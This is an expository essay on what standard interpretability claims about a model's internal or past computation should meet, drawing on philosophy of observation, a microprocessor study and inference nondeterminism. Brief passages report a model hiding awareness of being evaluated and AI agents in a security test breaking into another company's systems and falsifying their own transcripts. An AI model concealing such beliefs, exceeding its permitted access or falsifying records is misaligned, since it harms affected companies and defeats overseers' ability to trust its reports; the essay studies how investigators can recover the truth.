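# What standard interpretability claims about a model's past or internal computation should meet

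## What is recorded when a model runs and what is claimed about it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a large mathematical function that gets its abilities from training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so the people who built it usually don't know how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers record the numbers a network computes as it runs, process those numbers, and then report in ordinary words what the network represented, planned or believed. AI companies now use such reports in safety audits before releasing a model, so it matters how much of a report comes from the numbers and how much from the people describing them.

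In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic described how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for general readers, says the model starts "thinking" of rhyming words before it begins the second line, and then writes the line so as to reach one of them. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described Claude as planning the sentence "with the word 'rabbit' in mind".

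The model itself produced lists of numbers, computed at the line break after "grab it". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind the story, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later used a second network to re-express part of the computation as separate components. They looked at texts that activate each component and gave some components labels such as "rabbit". When they changed those components, the ending of the line changed. They called the whole pattern "planning". These later steps don't make the report wrong, but someone could doubt the second network, the label or the word "planning" without disputing the recorded numbers.

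### What happens in a run

Claude is a transformer, the network design used in most current language models. A run is one execution of the model on one input, including every number the model computes in the process.

First the software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special characters such as a line break. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. In the standard account, laid out in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), a second embedding encodes the token's position in the text. From here on, every position has its own list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as a running sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

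Each layer makes two additions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the list at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention part adds, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) adds. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for position $i$, a set of proportions $A_{ij}$ that fix how much to take from each position $j$. It derives a list $v_j$ from the residual stream at each of those positions and mixes them:

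$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

A final matrix converts the mixture into the head's contribution to the running sum. The condition $j \le i$ means that a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so the numbers at the line break cannot depend on words that come after it. Those numbers can affect the last word of the second line only if heads at later positions read from the line break. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions. "It chose the rhyme first" is therefore at least a claim about a specific place in the model and a specific path out of it.

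After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model uses the final position because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only that position has access to the entire input. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Later tokens can't affect the lists at earlier positions, so those lists come out the same each time, and numbers computed at the line break stay available while the model writes the whole next line.

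A model run involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are the embedding table and all the matrices that the heads, the feed-forward parts and the output step use. Training sets them, and every run reuses them unchanged. The network computes the activations anew on each run from the input it is given. They include the residual stream at each layer and position, the attention proportions, and the values of the individual units (neurons) inside the feed-forward parts. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers*, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a single token produces 131,072 numbers in the residual stream alone.

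A reader can learn nothing from most of those numbers individually. Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated the entire residual stream, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the design gives no particular meaning to the 700th number in the list, and researchers need another method to find the combinations that matter.

### The methods in brief

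A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They might collect activations from a few thousand lines of verse, half of them rhyming with "light", and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new lines, the property is decodable, meaning that some method can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

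A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by combining a few features from a very large set. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent something. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that such a decomposition is not unique.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or component, made to see what changes downstream. One kind is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run into the same place in another and see how the output changes. Another is steering, in which they add a chosen list of numbers to the residual stream.

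A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Hu and colleagues give the example of a group of interacting attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause.

### Readings, derived quantities and interpretations

Like most reports of its kind, the rhyme report has three layers. A reading is a value taken directly from the model, such as an activation or a weight. A derived quantity is a value computed from readings, such as a probe's score or the strength of a feature. An interpretation describes a reading or a derived quantity in words like "represents", "plans" or "believes".

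Readings taken from a model are excellent by the standards of most sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers know a model's weights and architecture in full, can observe it exactly and can reproduce experiments perfectly. They add that researchers still have to posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. The word "feature" makes this easy to miss. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for the thing in the world that the direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content, and finding a vehicle does not by itself establish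 what its content is.

The interpretation of a neuron can change even when the readings from it do not. One much-discussed neuron in an image-recognition model fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated concepts together at random. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, proposed in October 2026 that the neuron identifies pointy objects. The fox and car readings had not changed. The new description has some support because it also fits further readings that could have contradicted it. The neuron fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, still worried that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what any neuron does.

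Claims also differ in scope. A run claim is about what happened inside the model on one run, such as "On this couplet, Claude had settled on 'rabbit' by the line break." A mechanism claim, such as "Claude plans its rhymes," is about how the model computes something across a range of inputs, and it needs more evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they leave open whether their method missed planning in the others or the model doesn't always plan. They present their cases as existence proofs, but the unqualified "plans ahead" in Anthropic's public account is easy to read as a broader claim.

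Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested the mechanism claim directly in 23 openly available models, using ten families of rhymes. They define planning as having a forward part, in which the model creates representations at an earlier position that encode properties of a later goal word, and a backward part, in which it uses those representations to produce the words in between. Neither part requires anything like deliberation, and each can be tested. To test the backward part, they took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the final word again. Every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the middle of the line already made that rhyme more likely.

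With figures invented for the purpose, six claims sort like this:

| Claim | Layer | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| "At layer 12, over the line break, the first number in the residual stream was 0.37." | Reading | Run claim |
| "Feature 8,211 had a strength of 4.2 over the line break." | Derived quantity | Run claim |
| "Before it wrote the second line, the model planned to end on 'rabbit'." | Interpretation | Run claim |
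| "A probe names the rhyme family from the line-break activation in 90% of 1,000 couplets." | Derived quantity | Many runs, but not yet a mechanism claim |
| "This neuron identifies pointy objects." | Interpretation | Mechanism claim |
| "Language models settle on a rhyme before they write the line." | Interpretation | Mechanism claim |

Although the probe's 90% figure covers a thousand runs, it describes how well the probe does. It becomes a claim about how the model works only when someone adds that the model uses what the probe found.

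### Who relies on these claims

Developers make such claims before they release a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. These are run claims, and strong interpretations. The method behind them trains one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another copy to turn the text back into the activation. The derived quantity is therefore already English prose, which makes it easy to treat the text as a statement of what the model believed. The researchers checked their cases with independent methods. Anthropic has also described, in a section of a system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), inhibiting internal representations of evaluation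 awareness and auditing the model's behaviour under that change.

Demand for claims about a model's internal computation is also growing after release. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

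Researchers use one another's claims as starting points. Maar and colleagues based their tests on the Haiku findings, but objected that outsiders cannot reproduce them because the model is proprietary and the method is complex.

Outside auditors also need to make claims about particular runs, but they may have no activations to base them on. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog essay on the case, that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used. METR judged that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it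 evaluated. The investigators also could not query the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the word "activation" and did not find it.

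## Whether reading a model's internals counts as observing what it did

Suppose OpenAI had handed the investigators every activation from the agents' runs along with the transcripts. It is natural to think that they could then have stopped inferring and simply looked at what the agents did. The case for that view goes like this:

1. Anyone with full access to a model can read every weight, and every activation of a run, exactly.
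2. The weights and activations fix the output.
3. To read everything that fixes what a system does is to observe what it does.
4. So anyone who reads a model's weights and activations observes what the model did.

The first premise is well supported. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can change any part of a network at any moment, as precisely as they like, and compare this to a physicist being able to measure and move every atom at will. But someone has to record the activations or recompute them by re-running the model, which has problems of its own.

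The second premise needs a small correction. The weights and activations determine the scores for the next token, but the software often picks the token partly at random, so a complete record must also include the random draws.

The argument's third premise is wrong. The weights and the input determine every activation. If the premise were true, a person who had scrolled through the weights file and read the prompt would have observed the activations before anyone ran the model. Nobody would accept that, so reading numbers that determine a fact is not always enough to observe that fact.

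"What the model did" is also ambiguous. It can mean the arithmetic or something like "chose a rhyme and wrote towards it". The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing machine: the problem it solves, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's matrix multiplications at the last level, where researchers know nearly everything, and the aims of interpretability at the other two. They hold that the low-level facts determine the high-level ones, so two runs with identical numbers couldn't differ in whether the model planned. But it doesn't follow from this which numbers amount to a plan. A person has to supply a criterion for that, and premise 3 tacitly assumes one.

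### From the naked eye to instruments

A defender of the argument can answer that all observation goes beyond the raw signal. People see a dog rather than patches of brown, and perhaps a researcher with enough practice could see a plan in a model's activations just as directly. Philosophers of science have long debated what counts as observation, mostly in relation to microscopes and subatomic particles, and their answers apply fairly well to activations.

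The most permissive answer comes from Maxwell's *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962). Maxwell imagined a scientist called Jones who lived before microscopes and blamed disease on "crobes" too small to see. Philosophers of the day called the crobes convenient fictions, unobservable in principle. Then the microscope was invented, and people saw them. Maxwell pointed out that looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, and weak and strong microscopes forms a continuous series, with no natural point at which inference begins. Where people draw the line depends on their bodies, knowledge and instruments, so he thought it had no bearing on what exists. Carnap (1966) described the same continuum and noted that physicists count an electric current as observable because reading an ammeter is so simple and well established.

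Maxwell proposed to define observation by how quickly people can report. A sentence is "quickly decidable" if it describes a present situation and a reliable, reasonably sophisticated speaker can decide very quickly whether to assert it. "The first number over the line break is 0.37" qualifies. For a researcher who works with a display of features all day, "the rabbit feature is on" also qualifies, and with more practice "it's planning to end on 'rabbit'" might too. But quick reports can be wrong, as Maxwell's own example shows. He imagines glancing at a mirror and seeing a baby elephant standing on its head, which turns out to be Uncle Charles asleep with his mouth open. Speed is a poor reason to trust a report, because it comes from practice and people can practise making the same mistake.

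Someone who sees Uncle Charles in a mirror can turn round and look at him directly. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered this possibility of looking directly important. His 1980 book *The Scientific Image* defended constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his view that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", and that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is adequate in this sense. Roughly, such a theory is right about everything observable, and van Fraassen counts as observable what people can perceive without instruments. According to a review of the book, the London Review of Books' *The Scientific Image*, he accepts seeing the moons of Jupiter through a telescope as observation because an astronaut could go and look at them. He does not accept "observing" particles in a cloud chamber, where they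 leave visible trails, because nobody could go and look at the particles themselves.

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, suggests that we think of microscopes as engines that create new things to see rather than as windows onto a hidden world. He compares their images to rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations. Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can photograph it, but it moves when the viewer moves, and there is no coloured arch in the sky. A tree's reflection in a pond is also only an image, but we can look at the tree as well and check how tree, reflection and viewer line up. With a microscope, he says, we merely postulate that the image lines up with an object in this way.

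On this view, researchers observe only figures on a screen, never an activation, and they may or may not believe in anything inside the model. That seems too strict to be much use for readings, since nobody in the field seriously doubts that the software printed the number the network computed. But the test of the tree and the pond works well for derived quantities and interpretations. When the "rabbit" feature is strong, researchers have its strength and a collection of texts that activate it, but they can't observe the plan separately to check it against this evidence.

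### Instruments that agree

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that we could check what one instrument shows by using another instrument instead of the naked eye. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, he describes small dots that appear when biologists put blood platelets under an electron microscope. The biologists called them dense bodies, meaning only that they showed up there without staining. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope was producing them. The test used slices of platelet fixed to a tiny metal grid with a letter in every square. It compared pictures from the electron microscope with pictures from a fluorescence microscope, which records light that a stained specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places in every square, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong.

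Electron transmission and fluorescence are unrelated physical processes, so Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if both kept producing the same false pattern. He also stresses interference. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go through the wall, has much better reason to believe in that part than someone who only looks. He thinks users need surprisingly little theory of how the instrument works. Physicists once reversed their explanation of how the field emission microscope makes its pictures of molecules, and people went on trusting the pictures, rightly in his view. Scientists took a long time to trust microscopes. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned them from his laboratory, and in the 1860s scientists were still arguing over globules that turned out to be artifacts of the instrument.

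Interpretability methods can produce artifacts, which are results that come from the method rather than the model. Hu and colleagues argue that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it, and they collect cases from earlier work. Some methods meant to highlight the parts of an input a network responds to, or to generate an image of what a unit detects, produce convincing pictures that are only weakly connected to the computation. The result of activation patching can change with how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the effect. Sparse autoencoders trained independently on the same model may learn different individual features, although those features cover much the same broad regions of activation space. A claim that a feature had a strength of 4.2 is therefore relative to the autoencoder used, and another autoencoder might contain no such feature.

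Hacking's remedy is to compare methods that have little in common, which is harder in interpretability than in biology. A probe and a sparse autoencoder work on the same activations, and researchers often train them on similar text. If most of the verses that rhyme with "light" are also about the night sky, both methods may pick up the night sky, and their agreement would be weak evidence. Decoding and intervention make a better pair, and the rhyme study used both. The pair falls somewhat short of Skaer's grid, because Lindsey and colleagues got both the label "rabbit" and the target of the intervention from the second network, but it is still much better evidence than a label alone.

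Hacking also limits what he infers from agreement. Skaer's pictures showed that something was in the platelet, but not what it was or did. Hacking recalls that in 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later remarked that the title made no sense because there was so little theory of the gene at the time. Similarly, agreement between two interpretability methods can show that an activation contains a real structure, but calling that structure "planning" needs other support.

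### Signals, data and phenomena

In 1982 the philosopher Dudley Shapere proposed a definition of observation that doesn't require the eye. He argued that astronomers directly observe the centre of the Sun when they detect neutrinos. These particles rarely interact with matter, so the ones detected on Earth have most likely come from the core without interference. Light from the core takes about 10,000 years to reach the Sun's surface, according to the physicist Paul Langacker in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *the particle sleuths*, and by then physicists can learn little from it about the reactions that produced it. A later reply, *Shapere on Observation*, objects that Shapere's analysis is all-or-nothing while his examples are matters of probability. It reworks the analysis in terms of how much the information changes on the way, and argues that even this version doesn't give a sufficient condition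 for observation.

The amount of change is still a useful measure of quality, though. Copying an activation out of memory changes nothing, so a reading is about as direct as observation can get in Shapere's sense. The method used to produce a derived quantity may discard or distort a lot. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can measure part of the loss by comparing the rebuilt activation with the original. The difficulty for an interpretation is connecting the signal to what produced it. Physicists have a theory of which nuclear reactions produce neutrinos, so a detected neutrino is evidence about those reactions. Interpretability has no comparable theory of what activations a plan produces, so researchers may not know what an activation is evidence of, even when they have an exact copy of it.

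Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, thought that philosophers had spent too much effort on what people can see. Their example is that lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius, which nobody observes. Experimenters take many thermometer readings, which differ slightly because of factors such as impurities, the placing of the thermometer and when someone notices the melting. If the causes of variation are small, independent and as likely to push up as down, the average is a good estimate of the melting point, even if no single reading equals it. Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. Scientific theories explain phenomena rather than individual data points, which depend on too many passing accidents. Settling whether the experimenter "really sees" that lead melts at 327 degrees would not help anyone infer the melting point from the readings. Bogen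 (2011), in *"Saving the Phenomena" and Saving the Phenomena*, went further and argued that scientists have to commit themselves to causal mechanisms that they detect from data but that neither the senses nor the equipment register directly.

This account fits interpretability better than the others. Activations are data, and for this purpose so are the probe scores that researchers compute from them. The claim "Claude plans its rhymes" describes a phenomenon, and it is only as strong as the reasoning that connects it to the data.

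The statistics work differently, however. If a thermometer is a little off each time, repetition helps. If researchers repeat the same computation exactly, they get the same number again and learn nothing. Their uncertainty comes from the choice of couplets, layer and method. Take the invented probe that names the rhyme family in 90% of 1,000 couplets. If the couplets are a random sample, the standard error of that figure is

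$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or just under one percentage point. This says how far the 90% might move with another sample of similar couplets. It doesn't cover the possibility that the probe is tracking something other than rhyme, or that the model never uses what the probe finds, and a million more couplets of the same kind wouldn't help with either. Bogen and Woodward's average is a good estimate only once experimenters have got rid of systematic error, and in interpretability most of the risk seems to lie there.

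### A chip with nothing hidden

Complete access might make up for this, since interpretability researchers can inspect everything in a model and Skaer had only a few pictures of a dead cell. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much such access helps, using a system that people already understand.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough that a simulation of the chip could run old video games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Engineers know that the chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, and moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and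 Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, applied the standard methods of neuroscience, and compared the results with how the chip is known to work.

First they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and a game may or may not depend on a particular one, so it is a mistake to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that these are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

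Jonas and Kording next looked at how often each transistor switched on as the brightness of the latest pixel varied. A few responded strongly to brightness, as neurons in the visual system do, but none of the five they presented had a direct role in setting it. They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly identified that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic). For Pitfall it failed to detect influence in the opposite direction, and for Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.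 Both are important parts of the chip, but finding them revealed little about how it processes information.

Several of these methods closely resemble ones used in interpretability. Researchers delete components to see what breaks, label features by the inputs that activate them, and use sparse autoencoders to describe a large amount of activity in terms of simpler parts, as the six signals did. I think the experiment suggests that the methods' partial success should worry these researchers more than their failures. Some of the arrows between regions were right and some were wrong, and only someone with the engineers' knowledge of the chip could tell which were which.

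Jonas and Kording raise several fair objections to their own study. They call their use of the methods naïve. They simulated only the start of each game, which leaves much of the chip idle, and they think the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Interpretability researchers are better placed on some of these points, because they can write thousands of inputs that differ only in the rhyme.

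The microprocessor also differs from a neural network in that its games are programs stored in memory, whereas training puts a network's abilities into its weights. Studying the transistors therefore couldn't have revealed what is special about Donkey Kong. But the registers and adders are made of transistors, and the methods didn't lead to those either.

Complete access is still useful. The wiring diagram made the simulation possible, and Jonas and Kording expect that someone who already had the right hypothesis about a system's structure could test it fairly easily. But researchers still have to come up with that hypothesis.

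### What could be proved

Unlike a platelet or a chip, a network is a mathematical object, so statements about it are mathematical statements. Perhaps researchers should avoid the debate by proving these statements instead of gathering evidence for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that networks are artificial, formal objects, but they call interpretability a natural science rather than a formal one, because its researchers mostly want to understand how networks generalise and have little interest in theorems. That reason doesn't settle what researchers could prove about networks.

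Some proofs are easy. For example, the design of attention prevents later text from changing the activations at a line break. This holds for every input, and nobody needs to run the model to know it. A single calculation can also settle whether "rabbit" scores higher than "habit" on a particular prompt, and no further evidence is relevant.

Claims about mechanisms are harder, but part of the work is formal here too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own, over some set of inputs. They contrast this with the weaker requirement that explanation and model give the same outputs, which two quite different procedures could meet. One way to make "closely match" exact is

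$$\max_{u \in D}\ \max_{i}\ \lVert s_i(u) - x_i(u) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs, $x_i(u)$ is the model's activation at layer $i$ on input $u$, $s_i(u)$ is the activation that the explanation predicts, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error one will tolerate. If $D$ is a list of 1,000 couplets, a computer can check the inequality case by case. If $D$ is every text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about $10^{47}$ members, and only a proof that exploits the structure of the network could cover them all.

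Mathematical proof has two limits here. No one can formally define "English verse", so a theorem about a defined set still needs an argument that the set resembles real verse. Researchers also have to replace "the model plans its rhymes" with a formula, for instance that swapping in the line-break activation from a couplet with a different rhyme at least halves the probability of the original rhyme word. They can then calculate whether the formula is true of any given couplet, but they have to argue in words that it captures what people mean by planning. So mathematics can in principle settle statements about readings, and statements about derived quantities once someone has fixed the method, but it can settle an interpretation only through a definition that people might reject.

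### Strong and weak inferences

Sorting claims by how much they add to the readings is more useful than sorting them into observed and inferred. Maxwell and van Fraassen draw the line between observed and inferred in very different places, and neither place separates the reliable reports from the unreliable ones. Reporting a reading requires only the assumption that the equipment worked. A derived quantity also depends on a method, and anyone can repeat the calculation, though a different method might give a different answer. An interpretation adds a claim about what the numbers stand for or do, which more precise numbers cannot establish.

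The interpretation added to a reading can be very secure. Suppose the simulated 6502 is running and an engineer reports that a register holds the number 7. The readings are eight voltages, five low and three high, and the engineer infers the "7" from them. Nobody would hesitate to rely on that inference, because the designers chose the encoding, the engineer can predict the result when the chip adds 1 to the register, and changing one of the voltages changes the sum as the encoding predicts. The melting point of lead is also an inference, and it deserves more trust than any of the thermometer readings behind it.

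Researchers support the claim "the model planned to end on 'rabbit'" with a label for a component, based on the texts that activate it, and with the effect of changing that component. Training produced the encoding, so no designer can explain it, and researchers have to establish by experiment what an engineer could look up in a manual for a designed system.

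## Claims about a past run: logs, re-runs and inference from later states

An engineer can see what is in a register of the simulated 6502 only while the simulation is running. Language models present the same problem, because the software that runs them normally overwrites activations as soon as it has finished using them. By the time anyone asks whether Claude had settled on "rabbit" at the line break, the activations are usually gone.

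A claim about a finished run has three possible grounds. The first is activations logged during the run. Without those, researchers can run the model again on the same input, or reason backwards from what remains, such as the output or the activations at a later layer or token.

### Logged activations

A log is the best evidence for a claim about an activation's value in a past run. If the software saved the activation at layer 12 over the line break, and nobody has altered the file, researchers have the value the model computed in that run. Interpreting that value involves the same difficulties as interpreting one from a live run.

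However, the log contains only what someone decided in advance to save, and saving everything takes a lot of storage. At two bytes each, the 131,072 numbers in Gaperon's residual stream take up about 262 kilobytes per token, so a run of a million tokens would fill 262 gigabytes, not counting attention proportions. Developers can save space by logging only a few layers, or only a derived quantity such as a probe's score. The score takes up almost no space, but if someone later discovers that the probe was tracking the night sky instead of the rhyme, the log will have no activations on which to test a better probe.

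### What a re-run has to match

Since the weights and the input determine the activations, researchers can often recompute what nobody saved. But a re-run is a second event. It is evidence about the first only so far as the two match, and quite a lot has to match:

- the weights, down to the exact version, because one product name can cover several;
- the whole input, including any instructions the developer placed before the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever search engines or other tools returned;
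- the sampling choices, meaning the settings and random draws by which the software picked each token;
- the software and hardware;
- the batching, meaning how the server grouped this request with other people's.

A complete transcript records every token the model sampled, so researchers can feed the text back through the model and compute the activations at every position. The random draws matter only if researchers have the model generate the continuation again.

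Language-model services give different outputs for the same input even when a setting called temperature is zero, and so do models that people run on their own machines with standard software. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which would be expected to make the output the same every time.

### Why the same input gives different results

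Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab also added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

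This explains how results can differ, but not why a model would add the same numbers in a different order each time. The usual explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab argues is mostly wrong, is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results to the last digit. It also points out that the operations needed to run a language model normally don't add results in the order they finish.

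It attributes the differences between runs to batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software divides long sums among the chip's cores differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of additions. The server would give the same results if exactly the same set of requests came in again, but no single user controls how busy it is.

To measure the effect, the lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. This produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

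The lab then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 62% longer than the standard. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports building the same approach into another widely used system, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. That system also lets users attach a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, to each request, so they can repeat runs at temperatures above zero.

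Neither fix makes results identical on different equipment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another chip or software version may produce a different value, though it should do so consistently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version significantly changed responses. The problem was worst in models that write out long reasoning, because a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought.

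### When a re-run is evidence about the original

If everything matches, including the order of additions, the re-run reproduces the original activations exactly and is as good as a log. But that order can depend on how busy the server was, which usually nobody can reconstruct, so the re-run's activations will differ slightly from the originals, and this matters for some claims but not others.

Many probes score an activation $x$ by multiplying each of its numbers by a learned weight and adding up the results, written $w \cdot x$. If the re-run gives a slightly different activation $x'$, then

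$$|w \cdot x' - w \cdot x| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

so the error in the score is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two activations. Suppose $w$ has length 1, and researchers who repeat the re-run at many batch sizes never see the activation move by more than 0.1. If the original stayed within the same range, a re-run score of 4.2 means that the original score was between 4.1 and 4.3, well above a threshold of 2. A re-run score of 2.05 would leave it open on which side of the threshold the original fell.

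Generating a fresh continuation is riskier than recomputing activations. If someone tried to explain one of the eight "New York City" answers by asking the question again, they would almost certainly get "Queens", and from that word on they would be studying a different run. Feeding in the recorded answer avoids this. Fresh runs can show how often the model does something on a given input. If it ends the couplet on "rabbit" in 70 fresh runs out of 100, that is good evidence about its tendencies, but it doesn't show what the model had settled on in the original run.

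Researchers also need a way to check that they have the right weights and the whole input. Comparing the wording of outputs is a fairly crude check, because two runs can produce the same words from slightly different numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which shows differences that don't appear in the text. It also describes earlier work that compared outputs to detect whether a provider had quietly substituted a cheaper or less precise version of a model. If a provider saved token probabilities from the original run, researchers could check a re-run in a similar way, and the provider would need to store only a few numbers per token.

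### What later states still carry

Sometimes there is neither a log nor a model to run again, and investigators have only what the run left behind. Information theory puts a limit on what they can learn from it. The mutual information between two quantities $X$ and $Y$ measures how much, on average, someone learns about one by observing the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

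With a base-2 logarithm the answer comes out in bits, and it is zero when the two quantities are independent. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematical biologist Mike Steel apply this measure to knowledge of the past. As Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, state the data processing inequality, it concerns a chain in which a distant cause $D$ affects a nearer cause $P$, which affects an outcome $E$. If $D$ makes no difference to $E$ once $P$ is fixed, then

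$$I(E;D) \le I(P;D) \quad\text{and}\quad I(E;D) \le I(E;P)$$

A later state therefore can't hold more information about the distant past than the state in between. This limits every method of analysis, including future ones.

Suppose a model reads two fair, independent coin flips, $A$ and $B$, and a later state stores only whether they differ. If they do, the four possible outcomes shrink to two, heads–tails and tails–heads, so the later state holds 1 of the pair's 2 bits. But $A$ is heads in one of those outcomes and tails in the other, so it is as likely to be heads as before. In the formula, each combination of $A$ and the later state has probability $\tfrac14$, which equals $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$, so every logarithm is zero. The later state therefore holds 0 bits about $A$ alone, and the same is true of $B$.

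Suppose someone saved a copy of $A$, and it was heads. Since the later state shows that the two flips differ, $B$ must have been tails. The inequality still holds, because the copy didn't come through the later state. An investigator who had discarded the later state after finding no information about $A$ in it could not have recovered $B$.

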